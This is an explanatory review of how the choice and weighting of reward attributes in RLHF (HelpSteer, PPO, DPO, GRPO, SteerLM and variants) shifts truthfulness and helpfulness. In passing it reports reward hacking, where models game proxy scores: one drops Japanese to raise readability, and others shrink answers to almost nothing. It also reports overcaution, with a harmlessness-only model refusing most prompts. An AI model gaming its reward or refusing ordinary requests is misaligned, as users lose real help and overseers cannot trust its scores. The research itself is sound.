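# How the choice of reward attributes affects truthfulness and helpfulness in RLHF-trained language models

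## How attribute scores enter the training of a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its answers. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, but does not reliably follow instructions or keep to the facts. Developers therefore collect judgements of many answers, fit a second model to predict them, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The judges may be people or other AI models. They can give each answer one overall verdict, or score several of its qualities separately, such as correctness, clarity and wordiness. A quality that gets its own score is a *reward attribute*. The *reward-attribute composition* is the choice of which attributes enter the training signal, how they are weighted and how they are combined.

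The choice of attributes may affect qualities that nobody meant to change. Dropping the score for correctness, or adding one for detail, could lead to answers that contain more false claims or that people find less useful. A model is truthful if its answers contain no false claims, so declining to answer can be truthful. It is helpful if its answers serve the request, and in practice people or another model judge this.

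OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, is the best-known early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its training in three steps. First, 40 hired contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the researchers optimised the fine-tuned model against the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts. They wanted a helpful, honest and harmless model, but the reward model gave each answer a single number, with no separate term for any of these aims.

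### One prompt and its answers

HelpSteer, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, scores answers attribute by attribute. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, print the guidelines they gave to about 200 annotators, with a worked example. The prompt is a paragraph about blue light from screens and a request to summarise it in two sentences. Answer A copies the paragraph's opening sentence and stops. Answer B explains in two sentences that doctors link blue light with eye damage and that screens emit more of it because of their liquid crystal displays. Answer C makes much the same points in plainer words. The scores run from 0 to 4:

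| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

An annotator who scores each attribute separately can record that answer A is perfectly coherent but useless. An annotator who had to give one verdict would record only a preference for B over A.

A reward model extends such judgements to answers that nobody has annotated. It is usually a language model with a new last layer, which puts out a number instead of the next word. Where the data consist of preferences, most developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the probability of a preference depends on the difference between two rewards:

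P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises −log σ(r(B) − r(A)), averaged over all pairs in which the annotator chose B. If the model gives both answers the same reward, it predicts a probability of 0.5 that the annotator chose B, and the loss is 0.69. If B's reward is 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding any constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt does not change it. An answer with a reward of 4 on one prompt may therefore be no better than an answer with a reward of 2 on another.

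The alternative is regression. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used it for the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2*, training reward models with five outputs, one per attribute. A linear layer converts the model's internal representation at the end of the answer into five numbers, and training minimises the mean squared error against the annotators' scores. For answer A the targets are 0, 1, 4, 1 and 1, regardless of answer B. Each score level therefore means the same thing on every prompt. The researchers also argue that five targets carry more information than one preference, and that a model that must predict verbosity separately is less likely to mistake length for quality.

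A reward model can also have one output although its labels had several. UltraFeedback is a dataset in which GPT-4, not a person, scores each answer on four aspects. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, averaged the four scores, took the answer with the higher average as the preferred one, and trained on pairs with the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where the margin m grows with the gap between the two averages. The margin asks for a larger difference in reward where the annotated gap is larger. Here the composition enters before the reward model exists: anyone who wants different weights has to rebuild the pairs and train again. With five regression outputs a developer can reweight afterwards, at no cost.

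Policy training needs one number per answer, though, and the usual way to get it is a weighted sum. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

with no weight on complexity or verbosity. On the human scores above, this gives 2.6 for A and 7.6 for both B and C. Of the 5 points between A and B, helpfulness supplies 2.6, correctness 2.4 and coherence nothing. The researchers chose the weights because they best separated good from bad answers on the prompts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. That is a sensible criterion for a reward model, but it was not a test of which weights make the trained language model most truthful.

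### How four training methods use the scores

Researchers call the language model in training the *policy*. The standard objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for change:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer generated by the policy π, and π₀ is the model before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, as the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the answers the policy now generates. β sets the strength of the penalty for this movement. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

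This objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. Doubling all the attribute weights and β leaves the best policy unchanged, so the effect of a weight depends on its size relative to β. Adding an attribute that widens the spread of rewards also lets the best policy move further from the starting model, whatever the attribute measures.

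Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy on answers it has just written. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts β × log(π / π₀) from the score. A separate network, the value model, estimates the expected reward. PPO makes answers that beat this estimate more likely and limits the size of each update. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used the weighted sum as the reward, after subtracting its mean over the dataset's responses and dividing by its standard deviation. The size of the gap between two answers' scores therefore affects the updates. Before standardising, B beats A by 5 points, and without the correctness term it would beat A by 2.6. Their β was 0.003, so low that the exact solution would lie very far from the starting model. The run lasted only 64 steps, which probably also limited how far the policy moved.

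**DPO.** Direct preference optimisation needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the best policy for the reward, which turns out to be β × log(π / π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put into the Bradley-Terry loss, the prompt term cancels, and the loss for the pair B over A becomes

−log σ(β log[π(B) / π₀(B)] − β log[π(A) / π₀(A)])

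Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the policy still ranks the two wrongly. Attribute scores affect the loss only by determining which answer counts as chosen. In their first round for HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues chose by helpfulness alone and discarded ties, which left 7,221 training pairs. Under this rule, B and C would be discarded as a tie, and B over A would count the same as if B had led by a single point. In a further round, they had the policy write ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts and paired the answer with the highest weighted sum of attribute scores with the lowest, so the weights also determined which answers were used in training.

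Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that DPO takes less computing power and engineering work than PPO because the model doesn't have to generate text during training, but that DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, which may limit how much it explores.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which resembles PPO without the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the group's rewards provide the baseline. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely, is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that every token of an answer gets the same advantage, that the KL penalty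 is part of the loss, and that GRPO runs often sample far more answers per prompt than PPO runs.

Dividing by the standard deviation can leave the advantages unchanged when an attribute is removed from the reward. Suppose a group consists of answers A, B and C, with rewards of 2.6, 7.6 and 7.6. The mean is 5.93 and the standard deviation is 2.36, so the advantages are −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71. Without the correctness term, the rewards are 1.8, 4.4 and 4.4, but the advantages are the same because the remaining terms give the answers the same ranking and relative spacing. An attribute also has no effect when all the answers in a group score the same on it, as they do on coherence here.

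Subtracting the group's mean removes the arbitrary constant that a pairwise reward model may attach to each prompt. There is some disagreement about whether that constant does harm elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged, while Wang and colleagues consider it a difficulty when training a policy with a pairwise reward model. Both can be right, because the proof concerns the exact optimum, while a real PPO run compares rewards from many prompts and has to learn each prompt's baseline.

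The fourth method, *SteerLM*, uses supervised training at every stage. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) present it as an alternative to RLHF. They first trained a model to predict attribute scores from a prompt and an answer, and used it to label whole datasets, including one that had no attribute scores. Then they fine-tuned a language model on the labelled conversations, with the scores written into its input as text, for instance "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". The loss is the usual next-token prediction loss, conditional on the prompt and the labels. In an optional further step, the new model generates answers with the labels set to top quality, the attribute predictor scores those answers, and a second round of fine-tuning uses them with their predicted scores.

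In this procedure, the model learns what answers of each kind look like, including bad ones, and the user asks for the kind they want. It does not maximise a reward and has no β. When Wang and colleagues applied SteerLM to HelpSteer, they asked for a 4 on all five attributes. With the newer and much longer HelpSteer2 responses, asking for a 2 on complexity and verbosity gave better results. For HelpSteer2 they also added a step, SteerLM 2.0, because the original method does not ensure that an answer matches the labels in its prompt. The model writes ten answers to a prompt, and training raises the probability of those whose reward-model scores are closest to the requested ones. Because this step uses the reward model to train the policy, the method is somewhere between the original SteerLM and RLHF. The original form is still used for comparison. *Steerable by Design* (2026) fine-tuned a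 baseline model on 361,018 conversations with SteerLM-style lists of attributes and levels in the prompt.

Removing an attribute deletes a label from the prompt in SteerLM, but a term from the reward in PPO. The effects of removing an attribute in SteerLM therefore may not hold in PPO.

### What the attributes mean

Attribute names are a poor guide to what annotators scored. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which supply much of the data for experiments on reward composition, define their attributes as follows.

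| Dataset | Attribute | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (people, 0 to 4) | Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall |
| | Correctness | Facts without mistakes or inventions, and coverage of everything the instruction requires |
| | Coherence | Clarity and consistency, without contradiction or repetition |
| | Complexity | The level of language, from a child's to an expert's |
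| | Verbosity | Terse to long-winded or detailed, relative to what the prompt calls for |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4, 1 to 5) | Instruction-following | Fit with the goal and the restrictions in the prompt |
| | Truthfulness | Agreement with the prompt and with real-world knowledge, without self-contradiction |
| | Honesty | Whether the model knows what it does not know and expresses its uncertainty |
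| | Helpfulness | Useful and correct answers to the problem |

HelpSteer's correctness attribute covers more than truthfulness. An answer scores 4 only if it is accurate and includes every necessary detail, and 0 if the model does not attempt the task. "I don't know" should therefore score badly, although it asserts nothing false. Training on this attribute rewards a model for answering every question as well as for being accurate. UltraFeedback scores truthfulness separately from completeness, but its definition of helpfulness includes correct answers, so removing the truthfulness score does not remove every reward for truth. Self-contradiction lowers the coherence score in HelpSteer and the truthfulness score in UltraFeedback.

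Verbosity scores can also mislead. The HelpSteer guidelines allow a high score for either repetition or rich, insightful detail, and two answers of equal length can get different scores if their prompts call for different lengths. Verbosity also differs from detail level, which is the number of evidence-supported claims in an answer.

The two datasets also differ in who scored the answers: GPT-4 scored those in Cui and colleagues' dataset, and people scored those in HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues doubted that GPT-4's scores can be trusted when no person checks them. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they assume GPT-4 can stand in for a human annotator. They tried to make its scores more consistent by showing it four answers at once, describing each score level, and asking for written reasons. HelpSteer mostly had one annotator per answer, and HelpSteer2 raised this to at least three.

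Truthfulness, factual precision and honesty also need to be distinguished. Suppose a user asks who walked on the Moon first, and the model writes: "Neil Armstrong was the first, in July 1969. Buzz Aldrin was the second. Michael Collins was the third." The last claim is false because Collins stayed in orbit.

- *Truthfulness*: the answer fails, because it asserts something false.
- *Factual precision*, the share of checkable claims that evidence supports: there are four claims (the first man, the date, the second man, the third man) and three are right, so it is 75%. The detail level is 3.
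- *Honesty*, in UltraFeedback's sense: this depends on what the model had grounds to be sure of. If it was unsure about Collins and wrote the sentence flatly, the answer is dishonest. With "I am not certain, but I think Collins was the third" it would be honest, and still wrong about Collins.

Deleting the last sentence raises precision to 100% and leaves the detail level at 3. Deleting everything except "Neil Armstrong was the first" also raises precision to 100%, but lowers the detail level to 1. These two answers get the same reward if only precision is rewarded. Precision cannot be computed for the full refusal "I don't know" because it contains no claims. In RLHF, *honest* can also mean that a model should not fabricate information or mislead the user, as Ouyang and colleagues use it. This sense is closer to truthfulness than to expressing doubt.

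### Four ways to change a composition

Experimenters can alter the composition in four ways, and the weighted sum for answers A and B shows what each does to the signal.

1. *Remove an attribute.* Without correctness, B's lead shrinks from 5 points to 2.6. Without coherence it stays at 5, because both answers scored 4. The effect of a removal depends on how much the answers differ on the attribute, and on whether the remaining attributes already carry the same information.
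2. *Add an attribute.* Verbosity at a weight of 0.5 widens the lead to 5.5; at −0.5 it narrows it to 4.5. The addition can also be a signal from outside the annotations, such as an automatic check of each claim against a reference text.
3. *Change a weight.* Doubling the weight of correctness to 1.6 brings the lead to 7.4, and correctness then supplies about two thirds of it instead of half. SteerLM has no weights. The nearest thing to one is the level that the user requests.
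4. *Merge all attributes into an overall score.* The annotator gives one judgement of each answer, and the reward has no separate terms.

Cui and colleagues trained two versions of their reward model, one on the average of GPT-4's four aspect scores and the other on a single score from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 gave for overall quality. Both versions output one number, and they differ in how the annotator arrived at the label. Ivison and colleagues compare the same two kinds of label and call the averaged one "fine-grained", although a policy trained on it never receives four separate scores. GPT-4 scored the aspects with four answers side by side but gave the overall score to one answer at a time, so a difference between the resulting models may not come from the number of attributes.

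## Why rewarding one attribute can raise or lower another

Training can change an attribute that the reward does not include, because it raises or lowers the probability of whole answers, with all their qualities. A reward for helpfulness makes the model more truthful if the helpful answers to a prompt tend to be true, and less truthful if they tend to be false. The exact solution of the RLHF objective gives the size of this side effect.

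### The covariance rule

As before, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(R / β), where R is now the weighted sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … of the attribute scores.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) also uses this solution for attributes that must reach a minimum level. Instead of a fixed weight, each of these attributes has a multiplier that grows while the attribute is below its minimum and shrinks towards zero once the minimum is met. At any moment the multipliers enter R like ordinary weights, so the arithmetic below also covers constraints.

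To follow one attribute, r_j, write t for 1/β. At t = 0 the policy is the starting model, and as t grows the reward counts for more. Differentiating an answer's probability with respect to t gives

dπ/dt = π × (R − E[R])

so an answer gains probability if its reward is above the policy's current average for that prompt. Multiplying by r_j and adding up over all answers gives the change in the attribute's average:

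dE[r_j]/dt = Cov(r_j, R) = w₁Cov(r_j, r₁) + w₂Cov(r_j, r₂) + …

The covariance of two scores is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if answers that score high on one tend to score high on the other. One term of the sum is the attribute's own weight times its variance, which is never negative. The other terms can have either sign. If the attribute has no weight in the reward, they alone determine whether its score rises or falls.

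Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, prove the same rule for a single training step. A small enough step raises an attribute if the attribute's covariance with the reward, averaged over prompts, is positive, and lowers it if that average is negative.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model gives one of four answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 0.25. Answer A is accurate but leaves most of the question open. B is good on both counts, C is useful but partly wrong, and D is poor on both. With β at 0.2, three different rewards lead to these best policies:

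| Answer | Truth | Helpfulness | Start | Reward: helpfulness only | Reward: half each | Reward: truth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| *Average truth* | | | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| *Average helpfulness* | | | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

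The products of the deviations from the two means are −0.105 for A, 0.025 for B, −0.060 for C and 0.090 for D. Their average, the covariance, is −0.0125. Though small, it is enough that rewarding helpfulness alone lowers truth from 0.65 to 0.57. With half the weight on each attribute, both improve.

The variances are 0.1025 for truth and 0.075 for helpfulness, and the covariance is −0.0125. With weight w on truth and 1 − w on helpfulness, a small step changes truth in proportion to 0.1025w − 0.0125(1 − w), so truth rises when w is above about 0.11. The step changes helpfulness in proportion to 0.075(1 − w) − 0.0125w, so helpfulness rises when w is below about 0.86. Both attributes rise between these limits. At w = 0.05, truth falls even though the reward includes it. With a positive covariance, no pair of positive weights could make either attribute fall on a small step.

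The covariances change as the policy changes, even when the reward stays the same. Taking many small steps with the same reward has the same effect as lowering β. With equal weights, helpfulness rises from 0.71 at β = 0.2 to 0.75 at 0.1 and 0.76 at 0.05, but then drops to 0.73 at 0.025 and approaches 0.70 as β falls further, while truth climbs to 0.90. At first, the policy mainly shifts probability away from A and D, the least helpful answers. Later, it mainly shifts probability from C to B, which has the higher total reward but is less helpful, so the covariance of helpfulness with the reward becomes negative.

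### Nominal and effective weights

The weights in a reward formula are a poor guide to how strongly each attribute affects training. An attribute's effect depends on its weight times the standard deviation of its scores, because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Suppose annotators in the example had scored helpfulness from 0 to 10, and truth still from 0 to 1. Equal weights in the formula would then amount to 0.09 for truth and 0.91 for helpfulness on a common scale. Truth would fall, because its weight would be below the limit of 0.11.

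Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a version of this for GRPO, the method that compares answers within a group. For very large groups, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward, σ that of the total, and Xᵢ the sum of its covariances with the other rewards. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations come to 0.20 and 0.98. The advantage then reflects almost nothing but the second reward.

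Spread in a reward has the same effect even when it comes only from noise. Ichihara and colleagues built a simulated task with 50 possible actions and three rewards. All three rewards depended on the same underlying value of an action, but with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively, and the second also contained a negative multiple of the first. GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy rewards or learned them slowly. By the same reasoning, a noisy reward model for one attribute can outweigh a precise one for another.

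They found a similar imbalance when they trained models to translate English into Japanese, scoring accuracy and readability separately. In a run with Sarashina, readability had the larger standard deviation, and GRPO raised it from 0.70 to 0.86 while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually used no Japanese characters. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, preferred the trained Llama model's translations to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of cases.

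MO-GRPO, the proposed remedy, subtracts each reward's group mean and divides by its group standard deviation before adding the rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√K for K rewards. With this change, Llama's readability rose only to 0.69 and its accuracy to 0.66, and the judge preferred it in 68.8% of cases. The Qwen2.5-3B result is harder to explain, because the judge preferred the trained model in 88.8% of cases even though both its scores stayed within 0.01 of the untrained model's. Most of that improvement must be in something neither score measures.

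### Normalising each reward or only the total

GRPO's normalisation also hides differences between total rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the simplest case in *GDPO*, with two answers to a prompt and two rewards that are each either 0 or 1. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the answers' totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2 (using the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1). An answer that satisfies both rewards is therefore reinforced no more strongly than an answer that satisfies only one.

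Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores this distinction. But when Liu and colleagues tried this while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, the model never learned the required format (0% correct, against 76% with ordinary GRPO).

GDPO instead normalises each reward within its group, like MO-GRPO, then normalises the weighted sum over the whole training batch. Before the batch step, totals of 0 and 1 give −0.71 and 0.71, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41. In the tool-calling task, over five runs each, GDPO got the format right 81% of the time and had an average accuracy of 32.8%, against 30.2% for GRPO. It does not separate answers with equal totals in Liu and colleagues' own example, although they claim that it can. The first reward in that example is 1, 1 and 0 for three answers and the second is 0, 0 and 1, so with equal weights the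 normalised values cancel to zero for every answer.

The choice of normalisation affects ablations. For the three blue-light summaries in the previous section, removing correctness from the reward left GRPO's advantages unchanged. With per-reward normalisation, the same removal cuts the weighted sum to 45% of its size before the batch step, so this prompt loses influence relative to prompts on which the answers differ in coherence. The drawback of per-reward normalisation is that an attribute gets its full weight even when the answers barely differ on it, so scores of 3.9 and 4.0 have as much effect as scores of 0 and 4.

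Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when one attribute is much easier to improve than another. They trained three models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct final answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-7B, the model they studied most closely, solved 55.4% of AIME contest problems and exceeded the limit on 85.6%. After training with GRPO, it exceeded the limit on 2.1%, but its accuracy fell to 50.2%, although the two rewards had equal weight. With GDPO, its accuracy was 53.1%.

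Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long, but lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect. The training curves of the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model suggest that the smaller reductions did little because nearly all answers soon scored the same on length, which left little difference for the weight to scale. That model reached a full length score within about 100 steps.

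A conditional reward, which gave the model the length reward only if its answer was also correct, worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose to 57.7%, and 12.3% of answers were over the limit. Changing the weight now had a steady effect too. A developer could similarly make a reward for helpfulness or detail depend on a correctness score, but a correctness score for free text is much less reliable than a check of a final number.

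Normalising each reward separately gives the rewards equal spread but doesn't change the correlations between them. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards still raise each other's covariance with the total. Suppose three normalised rewards have equal weights, and two of them have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the third. By the formula of Ichihara and colleagues, the correlated rewards each have a correlation of 0.87 with the total, and the third has 0.46. If correctness and helpfulness are such a pair, as some labels suggest, a developer who rewards both is largely rewarding the same thing twice.

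*CorrGRPO* (2026) scales advantages using the correlations between rewards. When added to GDPO, it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor, so it cannot remove the double counting. The paper claims only that the two methods are compatible, not that combining them generally helps.

### Cross-objective interference

Lu and Jiang examined how often one attribute gets worse when a model is trained on several. They define *cross-objective interference* as a case where one attribute falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another improves. They compared nine existing ways of combining rewards or gradients, and computed almost all scores with fixed rules so that errors in a learned reward model would not affect the results.

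On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they used three scores. Accuracy requires the correct final answer in a marked box, and clarity requires any answer in the box plus visible steps. Conciseness requires an answer shorter than the average of all training answers so far, so the target moves down as answers get shorter. Qwen2.5-1.5B began with an accuracy of 0.020 and answers of 989 tokens. After training it had reached the following:

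| Rewarded attributes | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

In the clarity run, accuracy was not rewarded, but it rose from 0.020 to about 0.48 and then fell to 0.134. It probably rose because the model learned to include the box, which both scores require and which it seldom produced at first. Once most answers had a box, rewarding clarity no longer favored correct answers.

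Training on all three attributes led to accuracy a third lower than training on accuracy alone. But adding the other two attributes also cut accuracy's share of the reward weight from 100% to 33%, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from each change.

Interference depended heavily on the model. Lu and Jiang ran the nine methods and one of their own on three small models, and 19 of the 30 runs on MATH-500 showed interference, which lowered accuracy every time. Eighteen of these runs were on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the other was the plain weighted sum on Qwen3-1.7B. The pattern was similar in larger models, where accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. An ablation on one base model is therefore weak evidence about another.

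The covariance rule predicted declines reasonably well on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. One of the benchmark's scores is called "helpfulness", although it is only a word count capped at 150. This score's covariance with the reward was negative on 42% of training prompts, and the score ended 0.04 below its starting value, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs. The share of instructions that the model followed rose by 0.19.

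The rule missed larger declines. In a summarisation task, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, yet the covariance was negative on only 2% of prompts. In a coding task, the share of working programs fell from 0.565 to 0.424 without any sign of negative covariance. Lu and Jiang attribute such misses to the rule describing only a single step. This explanation seems incomplete, because many small steps with a positive covariance should add up to an improvement. The real updates must have differed from the ideal ones. They are not infinitely small, they rely on a few sampled answers, and a change made for one prompt alters the network's answers to others.

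Their remedy, COVER, tracks each attribute's covariance with the advantage and raises the attribute's weight whenever the running average of that covariance falls below a target. It never lowers a weight. On MATH-500, with the highest target they tried, COVER raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and reduced the drop between peak and final accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Accuracy's covariance never reached this target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until it made up 74% of the total. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from giving accuracy more weight as training goes on.

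COVER also reduced the loss of working programs from 0.141 to 0.090, again with longer outputs. It did not prevent the collapse in summarisation, because the weight rose too slowly. On Qwen2.5-7B, only the lowest of the four targets tested reliably reduced the loss of accuracy.

### Balancing gradients

Another approach keeps the scores separate and combines their gradients. An attribute's gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises its average score fastest. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). MGDA gives the gradients non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. If any direction improves every attribute, a small step along the combined gradient does too, normally by the same amount for each.

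Improving every attribute at the same rate can be a drawback, because an attribute that has almost finished improving slows the others. Suppose two attributes have gradients at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3. MGDA gives the gradients weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so both attributes improve at the same rate. Gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO) first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p. The second attribute then improves three times as fast as the first with p = 1, and nine times as fast with p = 2. For gradients at right angles, p = 2 gives the same update direction as adding the two rewards.

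Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. To save memory they used only the gradients of the model's last layer. On the test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the reward models gave these average scores:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| PPO on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
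| PPO on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Each single-reward run pushed the other attribute far below its starting level, as the covariance rule predicts for attributes that conflict. The model trained only on harmlessness refused to answer most prompts. GAPO improved both scores, but the scores came from the same reward models used in training. GPT-4o's judgements on 129 helpfulness prompts and 83 safety prompts also favoured GAPO with p = 1 over Safe RLHF, an earlier method that treats safety as a constraint. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a variant that accepts user-chosen weights mostly did better than a plain weighted sum when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse when they were 0.2 and 0.8.

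Interference also has causes other than conflicting gradients. Lu and Jiang measured the angles between the attributes' gradients on three models and found little or no conflict, although interference occurred. With MGDA, accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell 0.42 from its peak, the largest drop among the nine methods they tested. They did not test GAPO. Its published results concern one model and the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, so they are at most indirect evidence about truthfulness.

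### Limits of the theory

The covariance rule applies to scores, which can be wrong. Suppose the annotator in the four-answer example overlooks the errors in C and gives it 1.0 for truth instead of 0.5. With equal weights and β at 0.2, the best policy now chooses C with probability 0.64. The average truth score rises from 0.78 to 0.96, while actual truth falls from 0.65 to 0.64. With β at 1, actual truth would instead rise to 0.68. A lower β makes the policy optimise the flawed score harder, so the error matters more, as is usual in reward hacking.

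The ideal solution can also only redistribute probability among answers that the starting model already gives. If that model almost never abstains when it lacks the answer, a higher weight on truthfulness mostly shifts probability between its confident answers. The reward may or may not favour abstaining, but it can only reinforce abstentions that the model produces.

Finally, whether rewarding one attribute raises or lowers another depends on how the two covary among the current policy's own answers to the same prompt. Correlations in a labelled dataset usually pool many prompts and often several models. Easy questions tend to get answers that are both true and helpful, and hard questions tend to get answers that are neither. The pooled correlation can therefore be strongly positive even if the more helpful answers to any one question are less truthful.

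## What attribute labels and reward models show before any training

Attribute labels give a first indication of which qualities are likely to rise and fall together, before anyone trains a policy. The two HelpSteer datasets are useful for this because annotators scored every answer on five attributes. For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues collected scores for 37,120 answers, all from one model with 43 billion parameters. HelpSteer2 contains 21,362 answers, two per prompt. People wrote 6% of them, and models of several sizes and generations wrote the rest.

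| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Standard deviation, HelpSteer | Standard deviation, HelpSteer2 | Annotator agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.27 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.8525 | 0.9430 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.6348 | 0.4979 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.2361 | 0.1805 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.427 |
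| Verbosity | 0.2555 | 0.0600 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.548 |

### How much a helpfulness label reveals about correctness

Correctness and helpfulness scores share 73% of their variance (the squared correlation) in HelpSteer and 89% in HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, predicting an answer's correctness score from its helpfulness score alone gives a typical error of 0.42 points on the scale from 0 to 4. Removing correctness from a reward that keeps helpfulness therefore loses little information.

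In the HelpSteer labels, coherence, complexity and verbosity add almost nothing to correctness as predictors of helpfulness. In a regression, all four attributes together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and correctness alone explained 72.7%. Wang and colleagues report that all four contribute significantly, but with 37,000 answers even a tiny contribution is statistically significant.

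Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in correlation between helpfulness and correctness, from 0.85 to 0.94, to the stronger models behind HelpSteer2. Nearly all of these models' answers are coherent (the average score is 3.64 out of 4), so accuracy determines which ones are helpful. This is plausible, but HelpSteer2 also has more annotators per answer than its predecessor, which reduces noise, and it mixes weak and strong models. Because weak models tend to score lower than strong ones on both attributes, mixing them raises the correlation by itself.

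Some of the correlation also follows from the definitions, since the correctness score covers completeness as well as accuracy. The correlation between helpfulness and accuracy alone is probably lower than 0.94, but neither dataset has a separate accuracy score.

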